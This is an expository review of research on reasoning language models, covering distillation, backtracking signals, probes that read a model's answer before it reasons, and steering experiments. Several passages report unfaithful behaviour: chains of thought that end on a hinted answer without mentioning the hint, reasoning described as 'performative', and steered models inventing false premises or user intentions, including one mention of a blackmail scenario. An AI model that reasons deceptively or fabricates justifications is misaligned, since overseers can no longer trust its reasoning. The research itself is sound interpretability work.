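If distillation adds mechanisms, a distilled model should have features that its base model lacks. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) looked for such features with a crosscoder. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it describes two models' activations with one shared set of features. They compared DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters with their base models, using activations from halfway through each network.

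The base and distilled models shared most features. The features most specific to the distilled models included some for self-reflection, which often appeared with the word "wait", and some for verifying a result. Switching off the reasoning features made the distilled models less likely to write words such as "wait" or "therefore", but had little effect on the base models.

This shows that the features have an effect in the distilled models that they don't have in the base models, but not that distillation created them. Ward and colleagues found a direction for backtracking in base Llama that made only the distilled model backtrack, so distillation can also change what an existing direction does.

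Reasoning behaviours may be a small part of what distillation changes. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained a set of features to reproduce how distillation had changed the output of the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token position separately. A language model then classified a sample of 7,000 features. About 9% were directly related to reasoning behaviours, 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science and code, and 48% looked like ordinary language features.

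The MLP changes were necessary for the long reasoning. A model with the distilled model's attention and embeddings but the base model's MLPs showed little sign of long reasoning. Shifted embeddings are therefore not enough to make a base model reason at length, even if they affect how it processes the prompt.

The same study traced hesitation words such as "wait" to 2.4% of the features. Removing these features more than halved response length, yet accuracy did not fall on three of the four benchmarks. Much of the visible hesitation therefore seems unnecessary for solving these problems. It might matter more on questions with a lure, where the first answer is more likely to need revising.

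In very small models, distillation can transfer the style of reasoning without its benefit. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, distilled reasoning into models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and identified a part of the weight update associated with long, reflective answers. Removing this part eliminated at least 90% of the reflective words and raised average accuracy on MATH-500 problems from 13.9% to 24.7%, still below the 26.9% the models had scored before distillation. For two of the three sets of teachers, removing it was hard to distinguish from undoing the distillation. These results suggest that reflective language is not reliable evidence of successful correction.

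### Which layers the models depend on

A model's weights can change a lot while a computation stays in the same layers. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, disabled one layer at a time in base, instruct, distilled and RL-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Layers 15 and 18 in Llama and layer 23 in Qwen mattered most for mathematics in every version, and disabling any one of them cut accuracy by 60% to 80%. On factual questions, no single layer was as important.

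In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B and its R1-distilled version. On GSM8K, both models depended heavily on their shallow and middle layers. The distilled model was slightly more robust to losing deeper layers.

These results count against the idea that distillation builds a separate reasoning system elsewhere in the network. They are weaker evidence about mechanisms, because the same layer can compute something different after training. They also cannot separate the first response from the later reasoning, because disabling a layer removes it both when the model reads the prompt and when it writes each token.

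### Opening words that start the reasoning

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (October 2026), Wang, Dravid and colleagues showed that supplying the first two tokens of a base model's response can be enough to make it reason. For OLMo-3-7B, they chose a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay", because the model's sampled answers agreed with one another most after that opening. This raised the base model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a model trained by RL directly from the same base. With "Alright," as the opening, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 72% to 87%.

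RL seems to teach the models to start with words like "Okay" and "Alright". It raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65 in OLMo, and of "Alright," from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. The base and RL-trained models' predictions differed most in the first two tokens. After that, they were similar when the models were given the same text.

The words have this effect because of the texts they appeared in during earlier training. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning texts used in OLMo's mid-training, a late phase of training the base model. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and repeated the mid-training. Starting a response with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% with the unedited data.

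This fits the view that RL teaches models when to reason, but it may not hold widely. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and they did not study models that had supervised training before RL. The effect may also be unusually strong in OLMo, whose base model had already seen reasoning text.

The result also makes measurements at the last prompt token harder to interpret. The model's state there determines the first token of its response, so RL changes that state when it makes "Okay" more likely. But a model could start with "Okay" instead of "Answer" and still lean towards "boxer" as strongly as before. A difference between a base model and a reasoning model at the last prompt token is therefore not enough to establish a flip.

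### What this implies for misleading cues

Distillation seems more likely than RL to change a model's first response. It alters the embeddings, changes the weights far more than RL does, and may add a lot of technical knowledge. All of these changes could affect how a model responds to the boxer question before it reasons. If RL mainly taught a model when to calculate or check, the model would be more likely to start with its base model's leaning and correct it later.

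Any change after distillation could favour either answer. Better knowledge of probability might make "technician" the immediate answer, but *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* found that stereotyping rose after distillation, which would favour "boxer". Wide changes in token probabilities could also be mostly stylistic and leave the preference between the two answers unchanged.

None of these studies measured whether a model initially favours a lure. Almost all the problems they used were mathematical, and they scored the answers models gave after reasoning. A hybrid that recovers most of a reasoning model's accuracy on such problems might still follow a wrong hint when it has to answer immediately. Nobody has tested whether the vectors that improve its calculations would also help it reject the hint.

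## Backtracking in R1-Distill-Llama-8B: how a first guess is corrected

If a reasoning model still leans towards "boxer" when it starts to write, something in its reasoning has to replace that answer. The most visible candidate is backtracking, in which a model drops a line of reasoning or a possible answer and tries another, often after writing "Wait". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the internal signal behind backtracking in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

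### A signal that distillation put to new use

They collected the model's reasoning on 300 prompts and had GPT-4o mark the sentences that backtracked. They then fed the same text to base Llama-3.1-8B and recorded its activations at layer 10 of 32, about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. That is usually near the start of the preceding sentence. The steering vector is a difference between two averages:

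v = (mean activation before backtracking sentences) − (mean activation at the same positions across all sentences)

Adding v to R1-Distill's activations made the model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A vector computed from R1-Distill's own activations had about the same effect. The two vectors point in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.74). Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

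Ward and colleagues use "repurposed" to describe this contrast. The base model already computes a signal that tends to precede a change of course in the text, but the signal does not make it backtrack. Distillation seems to have connected this signal to backtracking. That would help explain why Venhoff and colleagues could not rebuild the same distilled model by steering base Llama.

The vector does more than promote a particular word, since it does not raise the output scores of "wait" or "but" when measured with the logit lens. Vectors from later layers do raise these scores but steer less effectively. Control vectors, such as one computed from deductive steps, had much less effect. Random noise also made R1-Distill write "Wait" somewhat more often, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any way.

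The direction is a poor detector of backtracking. It is active in many places where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that work together. They tested only one reasoning model.

The measure counts words and does not check whether answers improved. When the researchers read the flagged sentences, about 83% were real cases of backtracking, but backtracking includes switching to another method. In one output about an ant walking along the edges of a cube, "wait" introduced "another approach", although there was no mistake to correct. The experiment shows that distillation gave the model a way to change course, but not that the model uses it to correct errors caused by misleading cues, or that its initial tendencies stayed the same.

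### From an internal signal to the word "Wait"

Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, followed the signal through the layers of two other reasoning models. They used the logit lens to see which words each layer favoured, and divided the layers into three groups:

| What the layers favour | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Words about the amount of thinking, such as "detailed" or "concise" | Layers 8–15 | Layers 11–22 |
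| "But" and "however", in competition with "so" and "therefore" | Layers 16–21 | Layers 23–27 |
| "Wait" and similar words | Layers 22–27 | Layers 28–35 |

They found the first group by comparing prompts that asked for detailed reasoning with prompts that asked for concise reasoning. For the other two, they examined the model's state just before it wrote "Wait". On 200 school-level maths problems, the first model wrote "Wait" 535 times and the second wrote it 1,553 times. The whole sequence takes place within the single forward pass that produces "Wait".

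Steering then showed that the first group of layers influences the other two. Pushing the first group towards "detailed" made "but" more likely relative to "so" in the second group, and "Wait" more likely in the third. Pushing it towards "concise" or adding "Be concise" to the prompt had the opposite effect. The steering results also held for "Hmm" and for medical questions. Some of the link between the second and third groups comes from the measurement, because Du and colleagues counted "Wait" as both a turning word and a reflection word.

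The steered direction concerns how much the model thinks, and a model can think at length without treating its answer as possibly wrong. The study also examined only moments when the model wrote "Wait". The results describe how a decision to reconsider leads to that word, but they don't explain why a model reconsiders some wrong answers and not others.

Uncertainty may be part of the reason. *ReflCtrl* (2025) found a reflection direction whose activation correlates with the model's uncertainty. Suppressing reflection along this direction reduced the computation needed to generate answers by up to 43.2% without reducing accuracy, which means that many reflections make no difference. If uncertainty does trigger reflection, a model that confidently favours a lure is unlikely to reflect on it.

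### A first guess that keeps returning

Dang and colleagues studied another possible trigger, a conflict between the model's reasoning and its first guess, which they call "internal bias". They tested DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on letter counting, logic puzzles and competition mathematics.

When the first guess was far off, most of the extra reasoning came after the models had first reached their eventual answer. Within a task, they took about the same number of tokens to reach that answer whether the guess was close or not. In one letter-counting example, DeepSeek-R1 first guessed 2, then spelled out the word and counted 3. It expressed doubt about the result only after that count.

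In that example, the model corrected its guess by writing out the calculation, and the later "Wait" cast doubt on an answer that was already right. Counting reflective words is therefore a poor way to count corrections. A model can replace a wrong first guess by doing the calculation, then backtrack because the guess still influences it.

Two interventions on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B tested whether the first guess causes the extra reasoning. The first deleted the question once the model had reached an answer. As noted earlier, this shortened the reasoning, perhaps only because the model had less to recheck without the question. But it also weakened the link between the first guess and reasoning length. On letter counting, reasoning had been 31.5% longer for questions with more distant guesses, and this difference fell to 15.2%. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, it fell from 43.1% to 12.5%.

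The second intervention changed the guess itself. The researchers took the 500 letter-counting questions with the closest guesses and the 500 with the most distant ones. They fine-tuned the model on 50 rewordings of a plain statement about each question, such as how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry". The controls received the same kind of training on statements about other words:

| Questions | Statements in training | Mean length (tokens) | Accuracy |
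|---|---|---|---|
| Close first guess | Wrong, about other words | 355.5 | 89.5% |
| Close first guess | Wrong, about the same word | 454.9 | 83.4% |
| Distant first guess | Correct, about other words | 600.8 | 67.0% |
| Distant first guess | Correct, about the same word | 412.1 | 76.6% |

Planting a wrong answer lengthened the reasoning by 28%, and planting the right one shortened it by 31%. Wrong answers also made the length much more variable, so a minority of very long outputs probably accounts for much of the 28% increase.

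A planted wrong answer lowered accuracy by 6 points, and a planted right one raised it by 10. These changes count against the possibility, raised in the first section, that the initial disposition remains readable but has no influence on the answer. If the training did change the first guess on most questions, the reasoning overrode it most of the time but not always. However, the model could have recalled the planted statement partway through its reasoning, so the first guess may not account for the whole effect.

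The model's activations contain information about its first guess. A small neural network trained on the activations at the question's tokens predicted the most common direct answer 85% of the time, with five answers to choose from. At points just before the model reflected, the same method was right 72% of the time. The 72% isn't conclusive evidence that the guess is still represented there, because by then the model has often spelled out the word, and a predictor could work out the likely guess from that. The model's attention to the question also rose to more than four times its usual level at those points, which is one way the guess could return.

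In a further test, the researchers interrupted the reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. They used 100 questions on which the first guess was 2 and both the correct and the final answer were 3. On average, the model favored 3 over 2 after a single step of reasoning, in which it spelled out the word. In a subset where the first guess was especially strong, the change took several sentences.

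These results are good evidence for part of the correction account. A model with reasoning training can still start from a wrong answer, override it in writing, and be influenced by it afterwards. Additional training did not easily remove that influence. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on shortened versions of its own correct reasoning, its letter-counting outputs became about half as long but were still 27% longer for the questions with the more distant guesses.

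There is no matching measurement from before reasoning training, so training could have made the first guesses better or worse, and a partial flip would leave the same traces. The evidence is also indirect because the questions contained no misleading cues. When the model miscounts letters, the error comes from its own poor knowledge of spelling rather than from a suggestion in the prompt.

### How a hint spreads through the reasoning

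In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" when B was wrong. They sampled 100 answers to each question with the hint and 100 without, and kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each of these, they picked a chain of thought that ended on the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

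They then copied the opening sentences of that chain into a prompt that had the question but no hint, and had the model generate 100 continuations. They repeated this with one more sentence each time to measure how much of the hint's effect was already present in the text at each point.

The rate of hinted answers usually climbed gradually, with no single sentence responsible for most of the rise. The copied reasoning favoured B only mildly, so the model did not immediately reject it, even without the hint. Removing the hint therefore has less effect the later it is done, because the reasoning itself has become biased.

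The model also reconsidered less often when the prompt contained the hint, with "Wait" appearing 30% less often across all the chains of thought. The results of Dang and colleagues suggest that models reflect more when their reasoning disagrees with their first guess. A hint that pulls both towards B may therefore reduce reflection by removing the disagreement. Macar and colleagues did not measure the first guess, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

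Correction depends on the reasoning being at least partly independent of the lure. The Tulu-3 results suggested that calculations usually are, while recalling facts leaves more room for a hint to influence each step. But Macar and colleagues chose questions on which the hint worked and chains that had already gone wrong, so their results show how correction fails but don't measure how often it does.

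### Errors planted in the reasoning

Other researchers test correction by putting a mistake into a model's reasoning and watching whether it recovers. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) did this with nine open reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took chains of thought that led to correct answers and altered them at five points between 10% and 90% of the way through. Some alterations were wrong steps or invented mathematical facts, and others were harmless. The model then continued each altered chain eight times.

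The models mostly recovered, solving nearly all the problems in at least five of the eight attempts in most conditions. Results were worse for small models and when the alterations came early. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" or "let me check" were central to recovery. Paraphrasing the whole chain removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy, even though the content stayed the same. Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions sometimes more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

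Reasoning training also seems to help models find mistakes. von Recum and colleagues asked models, including the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, to locate the first error in a faulty solution. The Thinking version was right far more often on word sorting (50.8% against 2.8%) and on matching brackets (38.1% against 15.2%). It had almost no advantage on multistep arithmetic (76.4% against 76.0%).

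High recovery rates from planted errors probably overstate how well models correct their own lures. Every model could solve all the problems, and a different model had written the wrong steps. In a separate experiment on a blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues compared sentences taken from elsewhere with sentences the model itself might have written at that point. About a quarter of the sentences from elsewhere had no effect on the next stretch of reasoning, compared with 11% of the model's own. A planted error may be easy to reject because it looks out of place, whereas a lure is an answer the model itself tends to give.

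RL exposes a model to its own failures, which could help it recover from errors better than a distilled model does. Anand makes a similar claim, reporting that DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini recovered from planted arithmetic errors up to 90.2% of the time, while distilled models often ignored the error and gave the correct answer anyway. These results are a weak basis for a general rule because the 90.2% is a maximum, DeepSeek-R1 is many times larger than the models distilled from it, and a model that ignores an error but answers correctly has not been misled by it.

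Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, found no consistent advantage for RL across 15 open models. They interrupted a model's reasoning with a passage of its own reasoning about a different question, then checked whether it returned to the original problem and solved it. The rates below are for questions that all 15 models could solve without interruption:

| Model | Training | Recovery, maths | Recovery, coding |
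|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Supervised training, then RL | 79.7% | 47.9% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Distilled from QwQ-32B | 85.6% | 74.9% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | Distilled from QwQ-32B | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4% | 56.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 60.6% | 40.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with added RL | 82.4% | 65.1% |
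| DeepMath-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with added RL | 88.0% | 74.6% |

Both students of QwQ-32B recovered more often than their teacher, but the last three rows suggest that RL helps when it follows distillation. Li and Goyal confirmed this in a controlled experiment. They distilled small Qwen2.5 models from three teachers, using only correct solutions. One teacher, AM-Thinking-32B, is strong at mathematics but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Its students recovered less often than students of the other two, despite similar benchmark scores. RL then raised their recovery by 15.3% to 28.9% and closed the gap.

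A student model trained on text with no final errors can therefore still inherit a weakness in recovery, and RL can repair it. However, the interruptions were off-topic, and returning to the right question is a different skill from rejecting a tempting answer to it.

Recovery was worst when the interruption came at the start, before the model had restated the problem. When Li and Goyal kept the model's own first paragraph, average recovery exceeded 83.5% in all but two models. A misleading cue also acts from the start, but restating the question may not help much against it, since the restatement can repeat the cue.

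### Having a way to correct and starting to use it

In the first section, c was the share of lured starts that reasoning corrects. It combines two things. Let t be the share of lured starts on which the reasoning reopens the answer, whether by calculating it afresh or by backtracking, and let s be the share of those attempts that end on a different answer. Then

c = t × s

A model that nearly always succeeds when it reconsiders can still have a low c if it rarely reconsiders. Under the assumptions made earlier, R1-Distill-Llama-8B corrected about 23% of its lured starts. It could have reconsidered 26% of them and corrected 90% of those, or reconsidered 77% and corrected 30% of those.

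The experiments on backtracking and planted errors provide little evidence about t for lures. Steering with the direction found by Ward and colleagues triggers backtracking artificially, and the model may notice a planted error because it looks out of place. Neither shows what the model does when the wrong answer is its own and it is highly confident in that answer from the start.

One experiment separates recognising an error from acting on it. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) had a teacher model continue 85 incorrect solutions written by a student model, all to problems that the teacher could usually solve alone. The teacher often adopted the student's wrong conclusion, and its average rate of recovery ranged from 7% to 93% across five groups of cases. But when the researchers asked it to point out errors in the same text, 73% to 81% of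 the errors it flagged in each group were real. This doesn't show whether it missed others, but the teacher could often identify mistakes when asked that it otherwise accepted.

The failures with hints include both of these types. In *Thought Branches*, the hinted model reconsidered less often, which suggests a low t. When the OLMo-3 checkpoint worked out the correct answer but still gave the hinted one, it had reconsidered, but the correction failed at the last step.

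For the boxer question, s should be high, because comparing 995 with 5 is enough to answer it. Yet R1-Distill-Llama-8B remained highly vulnerable on base-rate questions. One plausible explanation is that its reasoning often starts from the stereotype, finds nothing that conflicts with it, and stops before considering the numbers. If so, distillation gave the model the ability to backtrack but did not make it use that ability when the cue is misleading.

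## Answers already present before reasoning: Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-OSS-20B

A model that seldom reconsiders the answer it first leans towards will usually end on that answer, however long it reasons. Several studies from 2026 provide evidence on how firmly models hold to their first leaning. Researchers read a model's answer before it had reasoned, and in two of the studies they also tried to change that answer. Their main tests used questions without misleading cues, so the results apply to such cues only indirectly.

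### Reading the answer at the end of the prompt

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested instruct versions of Google's Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion). The models reasoned briefly and then answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions. One kind asks whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into an iPhone. The others ask whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

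Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the probe read the activations at the final colon. To build it, the researchers took the average activation on training questions that the model went on to answer "yes" (μ_yes), and subtracted the average on those it answered "no" (μ_no):

w = μ_yes − μ_no

For a new question with activation x, the score is the cosine of the angle between x and w:

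s = (x · w) / (‖x‖ ‖w‖)

A higher score predicts "yes". The two options appeared in random order, so a habit of choosing option A could not help the probe. Its success is given as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The last column shows how much reasoning changed accuracy, averaged over the five models:

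| Task | AUC across the five models | Change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | +1 point |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0 points |
| Sports plausibility | 0.81–0.96 | +9 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | +10 points |

The probe seems to have detected the answer each model was leaning towards, not just the correct answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B answered only 67% of the anachronism questions correctly after reasoning, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.99, so it must have predicted many of the wrong answers too.

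Cox and colleagues attribute the probes' low AUCs on logical deduction to the models working out those answers while reasoning, but the results for individual models do not fit this explanation well. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on this task (24 points) and had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy was only 62%, so many of its answers may have been close to guesses, which no probe could predict.

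In two further tests, the researchers changed the reasoning text. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed the answer in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 pairs of model and task. Replacing it with an edited version that implied the opposite answer changed the answer far more often, in 52% to 78% of cases on anachronisms. An instruct model can therefore abandon its first leaning when the reasoning text contradicts it. But the contradictions in this test were added by editing, and a model's own reasoning may seldom contradict its first leaning.

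### How the reasoning accommodates a steered answer

To test whether the leaning affects the answer, Cox and colleagues steered the models along the probe direction at every position after the prompt. They used questions the model had answered correctly and always pushed towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. If a push only damages the model, its answers should become guesses, which would change about half of them on yes-or-no questions. The random pushes approached that level. Pushing along the probe direction changed more answers than random pushes did in every model and on every task, with the clearest margin in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, where random pushes had less effect.

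The written reasoning reached the new answer in two ways. In confabulation, the model invented a false premise that supported it. When steered towards "yes" on a question about Lionel Messi, one model wrote that Messi is a basketball player and drew the matching conclusion. In non-entailment, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow from them. One model correctly repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called that same statement implausible.

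In a random sample of 200 steered responses, a judge model labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment, and 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow. Steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have directly made the word "yes" more likely. The confabulations are better evidence that the direction carries meaning, because in those responses steering changed the content of the reasoning as well as the answer.

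### GPT-OSS-20B: a readable answer that steering does not move

The same experiments gave different results on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 on anachronisms but was considerably lower than in the instruct models on the other three tasks. Steering changed a negligible share of answers compared with the random pushes, even on anachronisms.

The anachronism result suggests a weak link between the model's first leaning and its final answer. The iPhone at Iwo Jima can make the model lean towards "anachronism" at the end of the prompt, and the chain of thought can reach the same verdict from the same detail. If the final answer depends on the chain of thought, changing the first leaning will have little effect. Cox and colleagues propose this explanation but call it speculation. The result would then resemble Liu and Sreedhar's finding in R1-Distill-Llama-8B,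 where they could read a bias distinction but not use it to steer the model.

This would mean that the initial disposition can be decoded but doesn't influence the answer, which is different from reasoning correcting it. On anachronisms, the initial disposition and the answer mostly agreed, so reasoning had little to override. Decoding was weaker on the other three tasks, which could mean either that reasoning corrected more answers or that the model had no clear disposition to begin with.

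The steering result may also reflect the method more than the model. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, and steering such a model may require a different technique. Random pushes also changed few of its answers, so the pushes may have been weak relative to its activations. However, the researchers had to account for random pushes so strong that fewer than half the outputs were readable, which suggests that the strongest pushes were not weak.

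Even a sound result from one reasoning model could not show that reasoning training weakened the link, because Cox and colleagues had no instruct version of GPT-OSS-20B for comparison. GPT-OSS-20B differs from the Gemma and Qwen models in developer, size, architecture and training data, and any of these could make its answers harder to steer. Among the instruct models, the larger ones resisted random pushes better.

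### Tool calls in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B

Steering does change the decisions of some reasoning models. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model calls an external tool, such as a weather service, or replies without one, in *Therefore I am. I Think*. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, which include requests that none of the available tools can satisfy.

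A linear probe at the end of the prompt predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. Its predictions became less accurate early in the reasoning and then recovered. Its predictions before the reasoning and at the end matched more than 80% of the time.

The steering vector was again a difference of averages, here between cases with and without a tool call. The researchers report that steering reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. These are the rates at the strongest setting, with 100 examples in each cell:

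| Model and benchmark | Tool call dropped | Tool call added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar strength from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none, so the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just on disturbing the model.

At its strongest setting, the push reversed 18% to 29% of Qwen3-4B's decisions with thinking off, and more with thinking on in all four comparisons. The push acts on every token, so a long chain of thought gives it more opportunities to affect the text. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, the unsteered model explained that it could not play music. The steered model's reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

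Invented justifications like this were common. On When2Call, two judge models agreed about 58 cases in which Qwen3-4B added a tool call under steering, and in 53 of them it had made up facts, settings or user intentions. When Qwen3-4B kept its tool call on that benchmark despite the steering, its average reasoning grew from 208 tokens to 477. Some of the extra text may have been correcting the effect of the steering, but the study does not test whether the model needed it to resist.

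This is the best evidence here that a signal readable before the reasoning can influence a reasoning model's decision. It does not show how much the model's natural leaning affects that decision, because the intervention began while the model was still reading the prompt and continued throughout its output. The intervention could have changed how the model understood the request, or biased the decision at the end. The probe may also have partly detected whether a suitable tool was available, since that is visible in the prompt and usually determines the right choice.

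### Earlier commitment on easier questions

Question difficulty explains some of the variation in how early an answer becomes readable. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the interpretability company Goodfire, compared MMLU exam questions, which mostly require recall, with harder GPQA questions. The study tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B.

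The researchers tracked the answer by probing the activations, interrupting the reasoning to force an answer, and asking another model to infer the answer from the text so far. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers often matched the final answer from the start, well before the other model could infer it from the text. The researchers call the reasoning that follows "performative", because it reads like deliberation over an answer the model already favours. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved together, as they would if the model needed the reasoning to find its answer.

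Model size had a similar effect to question difficulty. On MMLU, the probe could predict the full DeepSeek-R1's answer early in its reasoning. For the smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the reasoning. Small models may need to reason through questions that large models can answer from memory.

In 215 of 522 MMLU responses from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. Those responses averaged 0.020 reversals and second thoughts per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. Visible reconsideration is therefore more common when the model is uncertain, though it did not reliably occur when the probe's reading changed.

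One example closely resembles the correction of a lure. A question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3, but the line used Python 2 syntax. The probe predicted the Python 2 answer from the start and reached 90% confidence in it. At step 38, the reasoning turned to the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. The old syntax suggested a wrong answer, much as the stereotype does in the boxer question, and the version number in the prompt was enough to overcome it.

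*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found more such revisions on hard problems in mathematics, logic and science. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer. GPT-OSS-20B typically settled on its final answer 43% to 68% of the way through its reasoning, and in many responses it had confidently favoured a different answer earlier. We cannot tell from these figures how often the model keeps the answer it first favoured, because the researchers excluded questions that it answered correctly without reasoning.

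### Forecasts that reasoning rarely repairs

Reasoning does not always help with hard questions. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied models that Eternis trained with reinforcement learning to predict news events. They made the 32-billion-parameter version answer immediately and compared those answers with its usual answers after reasoning.

The model's immediate answer matched its most common reasoned answer on 67% of the main test questions, and on 56% and 64% of those in two sets from a different news source. Its stated confidence was nearly the same with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy on the main set by only 1.9 percentage points.

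When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning led to the right one only 4% of the time and kept the same wrong answer 72% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the model must have switched to another wrong answer. If we count every wrong answer as a lure, c is 28%, but only a seventh of those changes reached the right answer. The right answer was usually not even among the candidates the model considered likely at the start. A forecaster who lacks the relevant facts cannot recover them by thinking longer. Similarly, Tulu-3 gained little from reasoning on knowledge questions.

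The boxer question does supply the relevant facts, so the forecasting result probably understates how often reasoning could correct an answer prompted by a misleading cue. The forecasting result also doesn't show the effect of training, because the researchers did not run the forced-answer test on the model before its forecasting training.

### Do the studies conflict?

Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies comes from their tasks. Four of the studies include GPT-OSS-20B, so we can compare them on the same model. One of the four, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026), used probes to predict whether reasoning models would refuse a request.

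| GPT-OSS-20B's decision | When the outcome was readable |
|---|---|
| Is there an anachronism? | Before reasoning, AUC above 0.9 |
| Logic, social and sports questions | Only weakly before reasoning |
| Whether to call a tool | Before reasoning, with a dip soon after it starts |
| Whether to refuse a request | At the first token of reasoning, AUC 0.94 |
| Hard maths, logic and science problems | 43% to 68% of the way through |

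The same model can make some decisions almost at once and others only after long reasoning. Refusals and tool calls often depend on a feature visible in the prompt, whereas a hard mathematical answer has to be worked out. The social questions fit this pattern less well. Reasoning did not improve the instruct models' accuracy on them, and those models' answers could be read almost perfectly in advance, but GPT-OSS-20B's could not. This contrast is a better hint of a real difference between the models than the results on the logic questions.

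The probes also measured different things. Cox and colleagues, like Esakkiraja and colleagues, used probes that read one fixed position and separated two outcomes with a general meaning, such as "plausible" and "implausible". The probes used by Boppana and colleagues had to identify one of four option letters at any point in the reasoning. A probe that read a single token scored only 32% on this task, while one that combined information from many tokens scored 88%. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has no leaning, particularly on questions like the boxer one, where the competing answers change from item to item.

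The steering results differ less than they first appear to. GLM-Z1-9B's decisions on When2Call were readable before the reasoning, but the strongest steering removed only 11% of its tool calls, compared with 58% on BFCL using the same method. So a decision can be easy to read but hard to steer, even in a model that responds well to steering on another benchmark. The timing also differed, since Cox and colleagues began steering only after the prompt, while Esakkiraja and colleagues steered during it too. Neither result supports a general claim that reasoning training removes the link between a model's first leaning and its final answer.

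### What happens when the prompt is misleading

In a side test, Sarfati and colleagues added a fabricated news article to each of 489 forecasting questions. The smaller forecaster, with 8 billion parameters, adopted the false evidence on 84% of them and nearly always cited it openly. On another 15%, it mentioned the article but did not adopt the false evidence. A fake article offers what looks like evidence, so it is not quite a misleading cue in the sense used here. The researchers also did not force immediate answers, so we cannot tell whether the article affected the answer before the reasoning or during it.

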